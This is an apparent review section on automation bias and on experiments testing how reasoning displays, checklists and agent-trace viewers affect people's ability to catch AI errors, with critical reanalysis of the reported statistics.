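Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation requires and so missing failures. Automation bias means giving too much weight to an automated aid's advice. Van Rinsum and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Linda Skitka and others, describe two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid despite better evidence that it is wrong. For example, a reviewer might accept the invoice total because of a tick, even though "page 1 of 2" is in plain view. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, as when a reviewer never opens the card because no warning appeared.

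Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both phenomena in 2010 and traced them to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's time. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it. Paying less attention to a system that rarely fails can be sensible until it does fail, so complacency isn't simply laziness. People who supervise several agents while doing their own work face much the same competition for their time.

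Degani and Wiener recount that Boeing left items off the 757's normal checklist if an onboard computer already monitored them. Some airlines had their crews check these items anyway. Opponents of relying on the computer pointed to two crashes, in Detroit in 1987 and Dallas in 1988, in which crews took off with the flaps wrongly set and the automatic warning failed to sound.

Hayes reviews experiments in which confident participants rejected a decision aid's output, and others in which students relied too heavily on an aid of limited accuracy. Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat repeatedly found that people used a decision aid to save effort. An aid that saves effort on routine work may free people's attention for harder checks, or they may just do less.

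### When the agent fills in the checklist

| Checklist | Who answers it | Whose work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud questionnaire | Auditor | The company's |
| Cockpit checklist | Pilots | Their own |
| Agent's requirements checklist | The agent or other software | The agent's |

The main benefit Pincus found was that auditors gathered evidence more fully, which came from going through the questions themselves. A reviewer who receives a completed list does none of that searching, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit. If the agent ticks off requirements based on its own account of its work, the list also lacks the separate check that makes challenge and response useful, and resembles a do-list that one pilot has run alone. AgentGUI's automated manager improves on this by comparing each criterion with the files as well as the transcript.

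It is less clear whether the leniency that van Rinsum and colleagues observed would carry over to someone who only reads a completed checklist. The list gives the reader the same reassurance with less effort, which suggests that it would. But their auditors became more lenient after filling in the list themselves, and their ratings did not correlate with the number of items they had marked as missing. Filling in the list may have mattered more than the result, so someone who only reads it might be less affected. The lack of a correlation is weak evidence either way, because there were so few auditors in the checklist groups.

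The cockpit findings apply most directly when the reviewer has to respond to a checklist item, such as ticking "I have checked the tool outputs" before approving a run. Pilots sometimes answered checklist items without looking, despite extensive training and the risk to their own lives. Office workers checking an invoice total have less reason to be careful.

Agents could improve on the older checklists by writing a new one for each task, as Boritz and Timoshenko wanted auditors to do for each client. But an agent's mistake about the task will also affect the checklist it writes. For example, if it treats the first page of invoices as the full set, its checklist won't include an item about fetching the other pages.

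## Do people find more errors in structured reasoning or in plain text?

Most direct comparisons of formats use reasoning traces, the steps a language model writes out before answering. These are easier to check than agent traces because they contain no tool calls and usually concern a short question. In two experiments, people looked for planted errors in several formats. The results seem to conflict, since participants located errors best in simple text in one experiment but did worst with it in the other.

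### Six ways of writing a solution

Lim and colleagues showed 50 students solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual questions, all written by the same model in six formats. The plainest format that shows the model's working is step-by-step text, which a model produces when told to think step by step. In three other formats, the model writes a plan and carries it out (plan-then-solve), splits the question into smaller ones and answers them in turn (subproblem), or applies a general method for that type of problem (template). The last two are a direct answer and a majority vote among several step-by-step attempts.

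Each participant checked one problem for errors in all six formats, some of which contained a planted error. They could pick the faulty step, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Errors detected | False alarms | Right step picked | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step text | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 22% |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 26% |
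| Subproblems | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 22% |
| Templates | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 14% |
| Vote among attempts | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0% |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 6% |

The localisation figures ("Right step picked") cover only flawed solutions for which the participant picked a step. The remaining 10% of participants had no preference.

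Participants detected nearly all the errors in every format. They caught 92% of errors with both subproblems and step-by-step text, but their false-alarm rate was almost three times as high with subproblems. Five people raised false alarms with subproblems, compared with two with step-by-step text. Lim and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.24 for subproblems against step-by-step text and p = 0.42 for plan-then-solve, so chance could easily explain both gaps.

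Some of these false alarms may also reflect confusion rather than a belief that a step was wrong, because the analysis counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error. When solutions were flawed, participants gave that answer eight times in total for plans, subproblems and templates, and never for step-by-step text.

The localisation gaps are harder to dismiss as chance. The same test gives p = 0.004 for plan-then-solve against step-by-step text and p = 0.002 for templates. But Lim and colleagues planted errors in all six formats for only six problems, and in subproblems and templates for three more. The plan-then-solve figure rests on just six flawed texts, so one awkwardly placed error could lower it a lot. The planted errors may also have been harder to interpret in that format. Of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan-then-solve solution, none correctly identified the type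 of error, compared with 10 of 21 for step-by-step text. The formats also differed in wording and length.

The high detection rates are probably also partly due to the study's design. Participants read the same problem six times, so after a few versions they could compare a suspicious step with earlier ones. People who review an agent's work normally see only one trace.

Participants' preferences were a poor but not useless guide to their performance. Plan-then-solve was the most popular format overall, with 13 votes to 11 for step-by-step text. When asked which format best helped them evaluate a solution critically, 16 people chose subproblems, which had the most frequent false alarms, and six chose step-by-step text. But 16 said step-by-step text made errors easiest to detect, while nine said subproblems did.

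Lim and colleagues offer weak evidence for their warning that the preferred formats combine high trust with little willingness to verify. Participants said they would rely most on step-by-step text, rating it 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for plan-then-solve and about 3.5 for subproblems and templates. On a scale where 5 means "I would not verify it", plan-then-solve averaged 2.64 and step-by-step text 2.44, a small difference given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. Participants gave these ratings to correct solutions, so the ratings can't show whether any format would have lowered trust when an error was present.

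There was also little sign that structure helped readers see which steps matter. Participants picked the step that led most directly to the answer, and Lim and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.30 for step-by-step text, 0.26 for plan-then-solve, 0.19 for subproblems and 0.11 for templates.

### One solution in four displays

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning fixed and changed how it looked. They used school maths problems with solutions of four to seven steps. A language model tagged the facts, steps, formulas and calculations in each solution, and the researchers put the tagged content into four display templates. This controls content much better than generating each format with a separate prompt.

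The text display had a paragraph for each step, with formulas and calculations aligned. The highlighted-steps display kept the text but showed one step at a time and marked the key quantities in colour. The pseudo-code display turned each step into a line resembling computer code, next to a panel of current values. The graph showed quantities as boxes and operations as arrows between them.

The analysis covered 125 students, each of whom used one display to judge ten solutions. If they thought a solution was wrong, they also had to identify the faulty step.

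| Display | Correct verdicts | Right step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People gave more accurate verdicts and located errors more accurately with each of the three interactive displays than with text, and these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the interactive displays, and no two displays differed significantly in the time people took.

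The percentage of correct verdicts needs careful interpretation because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to fit nine types of error into a short session, and they acknowledge the imbalance. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often students call correct solutions wrong.

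It does still support a higher detection rate for the graph. Flawed solutions made up 90% of the total and sound ones 10%, so the detection rate H and false-alarm rate F are related to the share of correct verdicts A by

A = 0.9H + 0.1(1 − F)

Because F must lie between 0 and 1, H was between 70.6% and 81.7% with text and between 84.0% and 95.1% with the graph. Students in the graph group therefore caught a larger share of the errors, regardless of how either group judged the sound solutions.

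General suspicion is unlikely to fully explain why people found more errors with the graph. Someone who flags a solution on a hunch and guesses among four to seven steps will locate the error only about one time in five, but accuracy at locating errors was 19 percentage points higher with the graph than with text, a bigger gain than in verdicts. Some of that gain could come from the graph separating the steps clearly, which makes them easier to count, rather than from better understanding.

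It is much less clear that the graph itself caused the improvement. Unlike the text display, all the interactive displays put the problem and a summary of its key figures in a panel beside the solution, used the same colour for a quantity wherever it appeared, and had buttons for moving through the steps. The highlighted-steps display is the most informative comparison, because it had these extras but still presented the reasoning as text. Most of the graph's improvement over plain text also appeared with highlighted steps. The score for correct verdicts was 7.1 points higher with highlighted steps than with plain text, compared with 12.1 points higher with the graph. For locating errors, the gains were 13.2 and 19.1 points.

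The problem summary could be particularly useful. If a solution uses 12 tiles where the question had 10, a reader can spot the mismatch by looking across at the summary. That would fit Wickens and Carswell's advice to put related information close together. The experiment didn't test the summary, colours and buttons separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The paper also reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time. (H here is the Kruskal–Wallis statistic for comparing several groups, not the detection rate.) Three different outcomes are very unlikely to give identical values, so at least two are probably copying errors. The result fits the times worst, since no two displays differed significantly in time. The separate comparisons with text have different values for verdicts and localisation, and they are better evidence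 than the overall tests.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the displays on each of the nine error types and found no significant differences. They take the higher scores across most types as a sign that the benefit is general. It may be, but each student saw only one example of each type, so there are only about 31 judgements per type for each display. That is too few to tell whether a graph helps with, say, a missing step as much as with a wrong calculation.

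### Highlights and wrong answers

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller change to the display. They prompted models to tag the facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them. Readers then see matching coloured highlights, which should make it easier to trace a statement to its source.

The human experiment used 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. Each answer also had a plain version with the tags removed, so the two versions differed only in highlighting. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, with a limit of two minutes per answer.

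| Version | Average time | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Plain | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster and accepted more of the correct answers, but they also accepted far more of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, they were mainly more reluctant to flag answers as wrong (c rose from about 0.11 to 0.45), and to a lesser extent they were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.39 to 1.14).

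The result is harder to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues recorded a verdict of "incorrect" whenever a student ran out of time. The plain-text group was slower and probably ran out of time more often. This would have raised its score on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones, which is the pattern in the table.

The rule probably doesn't explain everything, though. If highlights did nothing except prevent timeouts, about 6.7% of plain-text judgements would have to have timed out to produce the gap on correct answers. The same timeout rate on wrong answers would raise the rejection rate there from 54.8% to only about 58%, well short of 72.2%. Timeouts could explain more if they were more common on wrong answers, which is possible because people may keep searching when something seems off.

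The estimates are also imprecise. If the reported standard deviations describe variation among students in two groups of similar size, the difference on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, and the difference on correct answers is less than one standard error. So the evidence that highlights made students miss errors is stronger than the evidence that highlights helped them recognise correct work.

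Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve verification overall, because models are usually right. Based on their figures, highlights raise the share of correct verdicts when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But that measure treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, highlights would lead to about 17 more missed errors and 51 fewer false alarms. At that error rate, highlights would be worth having only if a missed error did less than three times as much harm as a false alarm.

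An example from the study shows how highlighting can mislead. A passage described three fourth-quarter field goals by the same American football player, and the question asked how many he kicked in that quarter. The model highlighted only two and answered two. Both highlighted kicks were relevant, but readers had no reason to look at the third. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the format can create a false sense of reliability.

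### Clearer and more confident, but more careful?

Several other studies tried designs that make reasoning easier to follow, but did not test whether people catch more mistakes with them. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned a model's reasoning into an editable tree of topics and compared the tree with editable text. Sixteen participants used both displays to think about personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline.

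On seven-point scales, participants rated the tree layout 6.00 for making the logic easy to understand, and the text 3.44. With the tree, they also felt more aware of the model's assumptions (6.25 against 4.69) and more confident about their own decision (6.06 against 5.06). But their caution when reading the model's final response didn't change significantly. It averaged 4.31 with the tree and 3.56 with text. Seven people were more cautious with the tree, seven were less cautious, and two didn't change.

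One participant who became less cautious explained that working through the reasoning had given them a better understanding, so they trusted the response to reflect their feedback. That is a sensible reason to be less cautious about a personal dilemma, but it would be a worse one if the reasoning contained a factual error they had missed. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure error detection, and 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect on caution in either direction. The tree also paused to ask users for missing information, which may have made them more attentive regardless of the layout.

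*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller et al., 2025) compared raw reasoning text with two visual displays, a timeline and a set of nested blocks. The 18 participants understood the model's reasoning more accurately with the visual displays and found the work less demanding. Understanding the reasoning helps a reviewer check it, but a reviewer can summarize an argument well without noticing a false step.

In the pilot for that study, Felder and colleagues also tried a diagram of boxes and links with four experts, then dropped it. In dense traces, the diagram had no advantage over reading from left to right or top to bottom, because lines crossed and the experts had to search around the screen. The graphs that succeeded in Zhou and colleagues' study could stay simple because the solutions had at most seven steps. A graph of an agent run with dozens of tool calls might have the same problems as Felder and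 colleagues' diagram.

Some tools add automatic checks to the layout, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of structure. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe ReasonDiag, which diagrams the links between reasoning steps and flags suspected factual and logical errors. The 16 people they interviewed found it helpful for locating faulty steps, but that help may have come from the flags rather than the diagram.

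The preliminary survey for ReasonDiag helps explain why people want something better than raw text. Nine experienced users tried to diagnose a reasoning trace that contained errors. Many found such traces too long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect conclusions to their premises when the model backtracked or corrected itself. These complaints apply less to the short, tidy solutions in the error-finding experiments. Structure may therefore help more on long traces than those experiments could show, though a clearer overview could also encourage people to skip the details.

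### Why the results seem to disagree

The two main error-finding experiments were suited to measuring different things: Lim and colleagues' could mainly show changes in false alarms, and Zhou and colleagues' mainly changes in detection. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, people caught at least 91% of errors in every format, so a better format could change the number of false alarms but had little room to raise detection. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people saw nine flawed solutions and one sound one, so a better display could raise detection, but any effect on false alarms was hard to measure. A display that made people flag more solutions of every kind could produce both sets of results. Because the evidence for a difference in false alarms is weak, a display that improved detection without affecting false alarms could also produce them.

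The experiments also changed the solutions in different ways, since a plan or a template adds text, while Zhou and colleagues' graph rearranges the existing solution. The extra text could explain why the results conflict on localisation, the one measure on which both experiments found large differences. If a plan subtracts the discount and a later step adds it, a reader has to decide which is wrong. A template creates a similar problem, because an error might lie in the general method or in how the model applied it. Subproblems don't usually restate the solution this way, and readers located errors almost as well with them as with step-by-step text. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it, and the small set of flawed solutions may be enough to account for the conflict.

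Highlights present a more direct puzzle. Students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment caught more errors when the display used colour, while those in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment caught fewer. Zhou and colleagues even cite the earlier work as inspiration for their colour coding. Three differences could account for this:

- Zhou and colleagues coloured each quantity consistently in the problem, the summary and the solution, which makes a changed number easier to spot. Nguyen and colleagues let the model choose which facts to highlight, so the colours drew attention to the evidence it had used and away from what it had missed.
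- Students had to identify the faulty step in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which encourages a step-by-step search. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment they only had to accept or reject the answer, and they had a time limit.
- Wrong answers were much more common in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Students who noticed this would have had less reason to accept an answer because it looked well supported.

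Who chooses the emphasis matters most in agent traces, where the agent or its software usually decides what to highlight. Colour that links a figure to its source helps reviewers check it, but colour that marks what the agent considers important may mainly make the agent's conclusion more persuasive.

Readers also need to be able to check what they see. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose science and maths problems that their participants, who had finished high school, were unlikely to be able to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, others a summary of the reasoning and others the full reasoning trace, with 25 people in each group.

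| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected (calculated from overall accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | about 47% |
| Summary | 64.6% | about 48% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | about 45% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning made people more willing to accept correct answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. The study varied the amount of reasoning, not its layout, but the result suggests a limit on what any layout can achieve. Students can check a calculation about bathroom tiles using only what is on the screen, but if they don't know the physics behind a step, putting that step in a box won't help them judge whether it is right.

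### The missing comparison with prose

None of these experiments measures whether people find more errors in structured reasoning than in the same reasoning written as continuous prose. Lim and colleagues' simple text was already a series of numbered steps, since participants had to pick the faulty one from a list. Zhou and colleagues' text display gave each step its own paragraph. Both "plain" baselines therefore had much of the structure of a step list, which is the most common alternative to prose in agent interfaces. The two studies tested the effect of adding plans, colours, panels or graphs to reasoning that was already in steps.

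Other studies used baselines closer to ordinary text, but none of them tested whether people find more errors in a structured layout than in text. Nguyen and colleagues measured error detection but compared text with highlighted text, not with a list or diagram. Pang and colleagues compared text with new layouts, as did Felder and colleagues, but neither group measured whether people found errors.

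Displays that make quantities easy to compare seem to help people find errors in short calculations, but adding another layer of explanation may make errors harder to locate. Highlights can speed up a review, partly by making people more willing to accept what they read. The evidence doesn't support the common assumption that more structure is always better, and it gives no good reason to believe that prose makes people more vigilant than steps do.

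Researchers could make the missing comparison with little extra work by using Zhou and colleagues' materials. The tagged solutions separate content from display, so researchers could show each one as an unbroken paragraph and as a numbered list, with the same words and no colours, summary or buttons. They would also need to include more solutions that are correct.

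## Which displays of an agent's actions help people find its mistakes?

In an agent run, much of the evidence is on web pages or in files, and the agent's description of an action may not match what the action did. Few experiments have asked people to judge agent runs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues carried out three such experiments, all with Magentic-UI and each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

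### Small errors in a standard step list

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's normal step list, with screenshots beside it. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The results therefore show how often a person and an agent together reached a correct outcome, not how often the person noticed an error.

The aquarium task, which had the worst results, was to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.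 Only two people noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Part of the difficulty came from the question, because ticket prices varied by day. Of three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. A display can show that the agent made such a choice, but not which choice the user would have wanted.

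People did much better on the pizza task, completing it correctly in eight of nine attempts. In the other attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to an order for a Hawaiian pizza. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant needed to see the cart, because neither a more careful reading of the log nor a clearer layout of the same text would have revealed the mistake.

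The third task was to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website. Five of ten attempts failed, usually because the agent didn't scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section. Like the missing page of invoices, this was an error of omission. Another participant noticed that the agent had returned five of six relevant recipes and called that "probably good enough". Counting this as a missed error would measure the participant's standards as well as their vigilance.

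Several people looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. This saves time and will catch an absurd total, but it can miss a slightly wrong youth price because the total still looks plausible. Some also noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

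The study tested only one display, so it can't show that the step list caused any of these failures. But a detailed record with screenshots was not enough to prevent them when people were busy with other tasks.

### A flowchart, linked prose and a checklist

The next study compared three summary designs: a flowchart of the main actions, the linked prose, and the checklist with its list of assumptions. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged whether the results of finished runs were correct. They saw three runs with each design, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct one. The original step list was available beside every design.

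| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Correct output judged correctly | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 seconds |
| Linked prose | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. The times include thinking aloud and typing answers.)

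Each design in the ranking beat the one above it by only three judgements on wrong outputs. Fisher's exact test, which treats the judgements as independent, gives p = 0.14 even for the checklist against the flowchart.

A larger problem is that each design had its own three tasks, so a design would look better if its two wrong outputs were easier to spot. One wrong output in the flowchart condition was a link to the wrong set of dog genome files, which is hard to judge without knowing the databases. One in the checklist condition was a list of five gyms near a museum in West Virginia, and only two belonged on the list. A reviewer could reject it after finding one gym that didn't qualify.

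The scoring also differed between conditions, which may have raised the linked-prose condition's score. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers decided before the analysis when that answer would count as correct. It counted for both wrong outputs in the linked-prose condition, but for only one of the two in each of the other conditions.

The checklist's lead may come partly from people rereading the original step list, or from the extra two minutes they spent with the checklist. They referred back to the step list eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with linked prose. But time can't explain the whole ranking, because on wrong outputs people spent longer with the flowchart than with linked prose (427 seconds against 294) and still caught fewer errors.

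Linked prose is the closest thing to a prose condition in research on agent traces, but the comparison is far from a fair test of layout because the paragraph, flowchart and checklist contained different facts. Only the checklist listed the agent's assumptions. Participants praised this list, and two used it to find errors. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". This advantage comes from the checklist's content, so a paragraph that included the same information could share it.

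People's explanations for their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Six of the 12 people accepted a wrong output at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar. Another believed the answer because the steps seemed logical. Four people cited supporting evidence, including one who marked a wrong result as correct after seeing the information they would have relied on themselves.

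Looking at the process sometimes helped. One participant caught an error because the steps never included reading the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children, which the question required. A flowchart can reveal a missing step to someone who knows it belongs there. It is less useful when every expected step is present but one of them went wrong, and another participant made a similar complaint.

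People's preferences again depended on the question. On average, participants liked the full step list least of the four displays. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking, the step list came first on average because of its detail. The flowchart came last, and nobody ranked it first.

### One interface that combined them

In the controlled study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the standard step list with a version that also had the checklist, the assumptions, a short linked summary, and highlights on the text and screenshots. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant part of the trace.

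Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with one interface and four different outputs with the other. Half of the outputs were wrong. One put the saving from annual passes to a Philadelphia museum at $195 instead of $265. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the tasks assigned to each, which fixed the main flaw of the previous study. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per output and could use the web freely.

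Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations after correcting for small samples (Hedges' g, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.94). The result is therefore compatible with a substantial improvement, no effect or a moderate decline.

The published accuracy and confidence figures also make it possible to work out how many errors people caught.

| | Standard step list | Combined interface |
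|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong outputs detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean confidence when detecting an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Mean confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People found 54% of the wrong outputs with each interface, so there is no sign that the added structure helped them find more. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Twenty-four wrong outputs per interface are too few to rule out a real difference in either direction.

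People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the combined interface and 271 with the step list. This is a medium-sized effect (g = −0.65), although its interval also just includes zero. If the saving is real, a reviewer with a fixed number of traces could spend the extra time on harder ones, provided they could tell which ones were hard.

When people missed an error, they were more confident with the combined interface than with the step list, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. The effect was large (g = 0.85), but its interval ran from 0.01 to 1.88. With the step list, people were also 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct output than when they accepted a wrong one, so a team could have used low confidence to pick out approvals for a second look. With the combined interface, that gap disappeared, and confidence was slightly higher for the wrong outputs.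 This result is worrying, but it needs replication because the averages rest on just 11 missed errors per interface.

The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and again ticked any requirement that the agent's account described as met. A yellow question mark meant "unknown", and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. The symbols could therefore make a failure easier to spot if the agent admitted it, but if the agent wrongly claimed success, the green tick made that claim more prominent. One participant said of the interface that "it's 100% confident" because of the tick.

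Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that wrongly ticked requirements might have raised confidence. Their study can't isolate this effect, because the highlights, links and summary changed at the same time. Testing a version with independently checked ticks, and another with the same requirements but no ticks, would show whether the wrong ticks raised confidence.

Participants less often justified wrong approvals by saying the agent's process was reasonable than in the previous study, but some still did. One approved an output after deciding that the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Many checked the parts that had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed a mistake elsewhere.

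Free access to the web may have hidden some differences between the interfaces. Many participants checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which works well but removes most of the benefit of delegating it. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The interface also benefited from carefully made annotations, and software that generated them automatically would add mistakes.

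### Faster answers and better error detection

Other tools for viewing traces have produced larger improvements, but mostly on easier questions. Zhao and colleagues found that AgentGUI cut the time per question by 38%, from 145 seconds with the existing dashboard to 90. Their eight participants also answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80% with the dashboard, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration.

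The clearest time savings were on questions about how long the agent had spent on parts of the run and which files it had produced. The quiz also gave guidance on where to find the relevant information, which removes much of the work of finding an error. The hard part of checking the invoice total is knowing that the page fields matter, and a reviewer who was told to look at them would probably find "page 1 of 2" in any display that included it.

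Yan and colleagues' study of VibeTrace, a tool they developed after interviewing users of coding agents, came closer to testing whether people can find errors. VibeTrace shows a run as a graph in which larger nodes represent longer actions and red nodes represent failed ones. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, answering five with the graph and five with the plain log of OpenCode, the coding agent that VibeTrace builds on.

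Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with the graph and 76% with the log. They took an average of 44.0 seconds with the graph and 99.7 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant. Of the experiments with real agent traces, this one gives the best evidence that a graph can help people understand what happened.

It is less certain how far the display helps people detect mistakes. The overall score combines questions about the process, the location of an error and its cause. A question about which step failed also reveals that a step failed. The experiment had no equivalent of a sound trace that participants might wrongly reject, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

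The red nodes account for some of VibeTrace's advantage, but they mark only failures that the software can recognise, such as a command that returns an error. The invoice agent's incomplete retrieval would look normal. VibeTrace's advantage is therefore largest for failures that leave an explicit sign. Reviewers can easily scroll past these in a long terminal log, but automated checks can also catch them.

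In a case from the same project, this marking led an expert user to the right part of a run, but the explanation came from a written summary. The user had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and write up the results as a web page. The graph showed three red nodes in one branch. The user opened them and found that the first, a temporary limit on web searches, had done no lasting harm. The other two involved failed attempts to save the agent's notes. To learn how these failures affected the result, the user opened the summary at the final node, which explained that the agent had lacked a tool for writing files.

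Knowing that a run has failed also changes the task. Epperson and colleagues gave six people experienced with language models two failed runs by a team of agents, along with the expected answers and the agents' wrong ones. In one run, the agents had to report the number of at bats for the player with the most walks on the 1977 New York Yankees baseball team. Participants examined one run with AGDebugger, a tool for editing agents' messages and restarting a run from an earlier point, and the other with a version that lacked the restart feature and the overview diagram.

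The six participants described the errors equally well with both versions. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit, and five of them preferred the full tool. Six people are too few to show that the two versions are equivalent, but this is another example of a popular feature that had no visible effect on diagnosis.

The advantage of AGDebugger is that it lets people test a suspicion. If a reader thinks a vague instruction caused the failure, they can rewrite it and see what the agents do next. Fixing a run was still difficult. Eight further participants had a list of the known errors and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer, and two succeeded. Both had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Others were often unsure whether an edit had changed anything, because the agents could respond differently each time even without one.

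A display can also show the evidence itself instead of describing it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that reopens the web pages an agent relied on with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, whereas an ordinary link might open the same website without them. A user who asked for apartments in one city can see on the page that the agent searched in another, and can correct the search there.

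Step lists are tiresome to check partly because they include so much that reviewers don't need. In the analysis behind HANSEL, two researchers examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only 25% of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, abandoned searches and failed attempts. Cutting them would shorten the review considerably, but the software may also cut evidence. HANSEL left out 14% of the pages that the researchers considered evidence.

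In a study with 14 people, Zhang and colleagues found that HANSEL reduced the time and effort people needed on tasks they completed correctly. Comparing only correct completions is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, but the time saving doesn't indicate how many errors people missed.

### What trained evaluators find in transcripts

People who build benchmarks read agent transcripts more carefully than most users would, following written rules and often working in pairs. How often they agree gives some idea of what a reader can learn from a trace under good conditions.

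People appear to be fairly reliable at judging whether a run succeeded when the criteria are explicit. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI read the instructions, action history and screenshots of computer-use runs and marked each item of a rubric as a pass or fail. Two people independently labelled a sample of the runs and agreed about overall success in 89% to 99% of them, depending on the agent.

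Agreement about where a run went wrong can be much lower. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had 22 computer science students look for the root cause in long failed runs. Pairs of students named the same step 40.3% of the time, came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The students knew that each run had failed, and they had factual summaries to help them navigate.

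Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as a cause, not what happened. If an agent misreads a page, plans around the misreading and then ignores a warning, a reader could reasonably blame any of these steps. *ATBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when three graduate students classified 50 unsafe runs. They matched the benchmark's audited labels about 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the type of harm, but 67% of the time on how the agent had failed.

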